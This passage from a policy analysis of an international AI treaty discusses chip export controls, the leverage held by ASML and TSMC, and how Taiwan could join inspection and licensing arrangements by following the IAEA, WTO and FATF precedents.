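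Both approaches depend on the states that control the chip supply. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) recounts how the United States issued an AI Diffusion Rule to control the spread of chips worldwide, and the next administration declined to enforce it and moved to rescind it, though it kept other controls on advanced chips. If a treaty relied on chip denial, the parties would need to write the restriction into the treaty and their own statutes so that one government could not end it by changing policy. If the United States stayed out altogether, much of the leverage would pass to the companies that make the chips and the chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues report that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

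### Taiwan

Taiwan could therefore matter more to such a treaty than most parties would, but it cannot easily join. China claims the island as its territory, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Read literally, the draft by Scher and colleagues would treat TSMC as an entity outside any party and create a presumption against selling it the machines it needs.

One proposal follows the nuclear model. It describes Taiwan as outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Taiwan's government has said that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Under the proposal, Taiwan could similarly declare that it follows the AI agreement and open its sites to inspectors.

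That would be enough for tracking chips but not for licensing. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP in a data center near Taipei, and the host-state rule applies. If China is a party, it may say that the run is on its territory and that only it can license it. China would then be the licensor on paper, although its officials cannot enter the building to inspect the run. Taiwan's own regulator could inspect it, but the other parties would have no duty to accept its license.

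The treaty could avoid this by giving the duty to whichever authority actually administers a place, without saying whether it is a state. The World Trade Organization did something similar when Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues would need little change, because it is already written in terms of jurisdictions. It is partly modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and has both China and Hong Kong as members.

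Beijing would have to agree, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues it would hold a veto. It has tolerated IAEA inspections in Taiwan for decades, which is some reason to think it might accept a similar arrangement for data centers. Taiwan could still find the terms hard to accept, because it would have to enforce thresholds on its own industry without a vote when the parties changed them.
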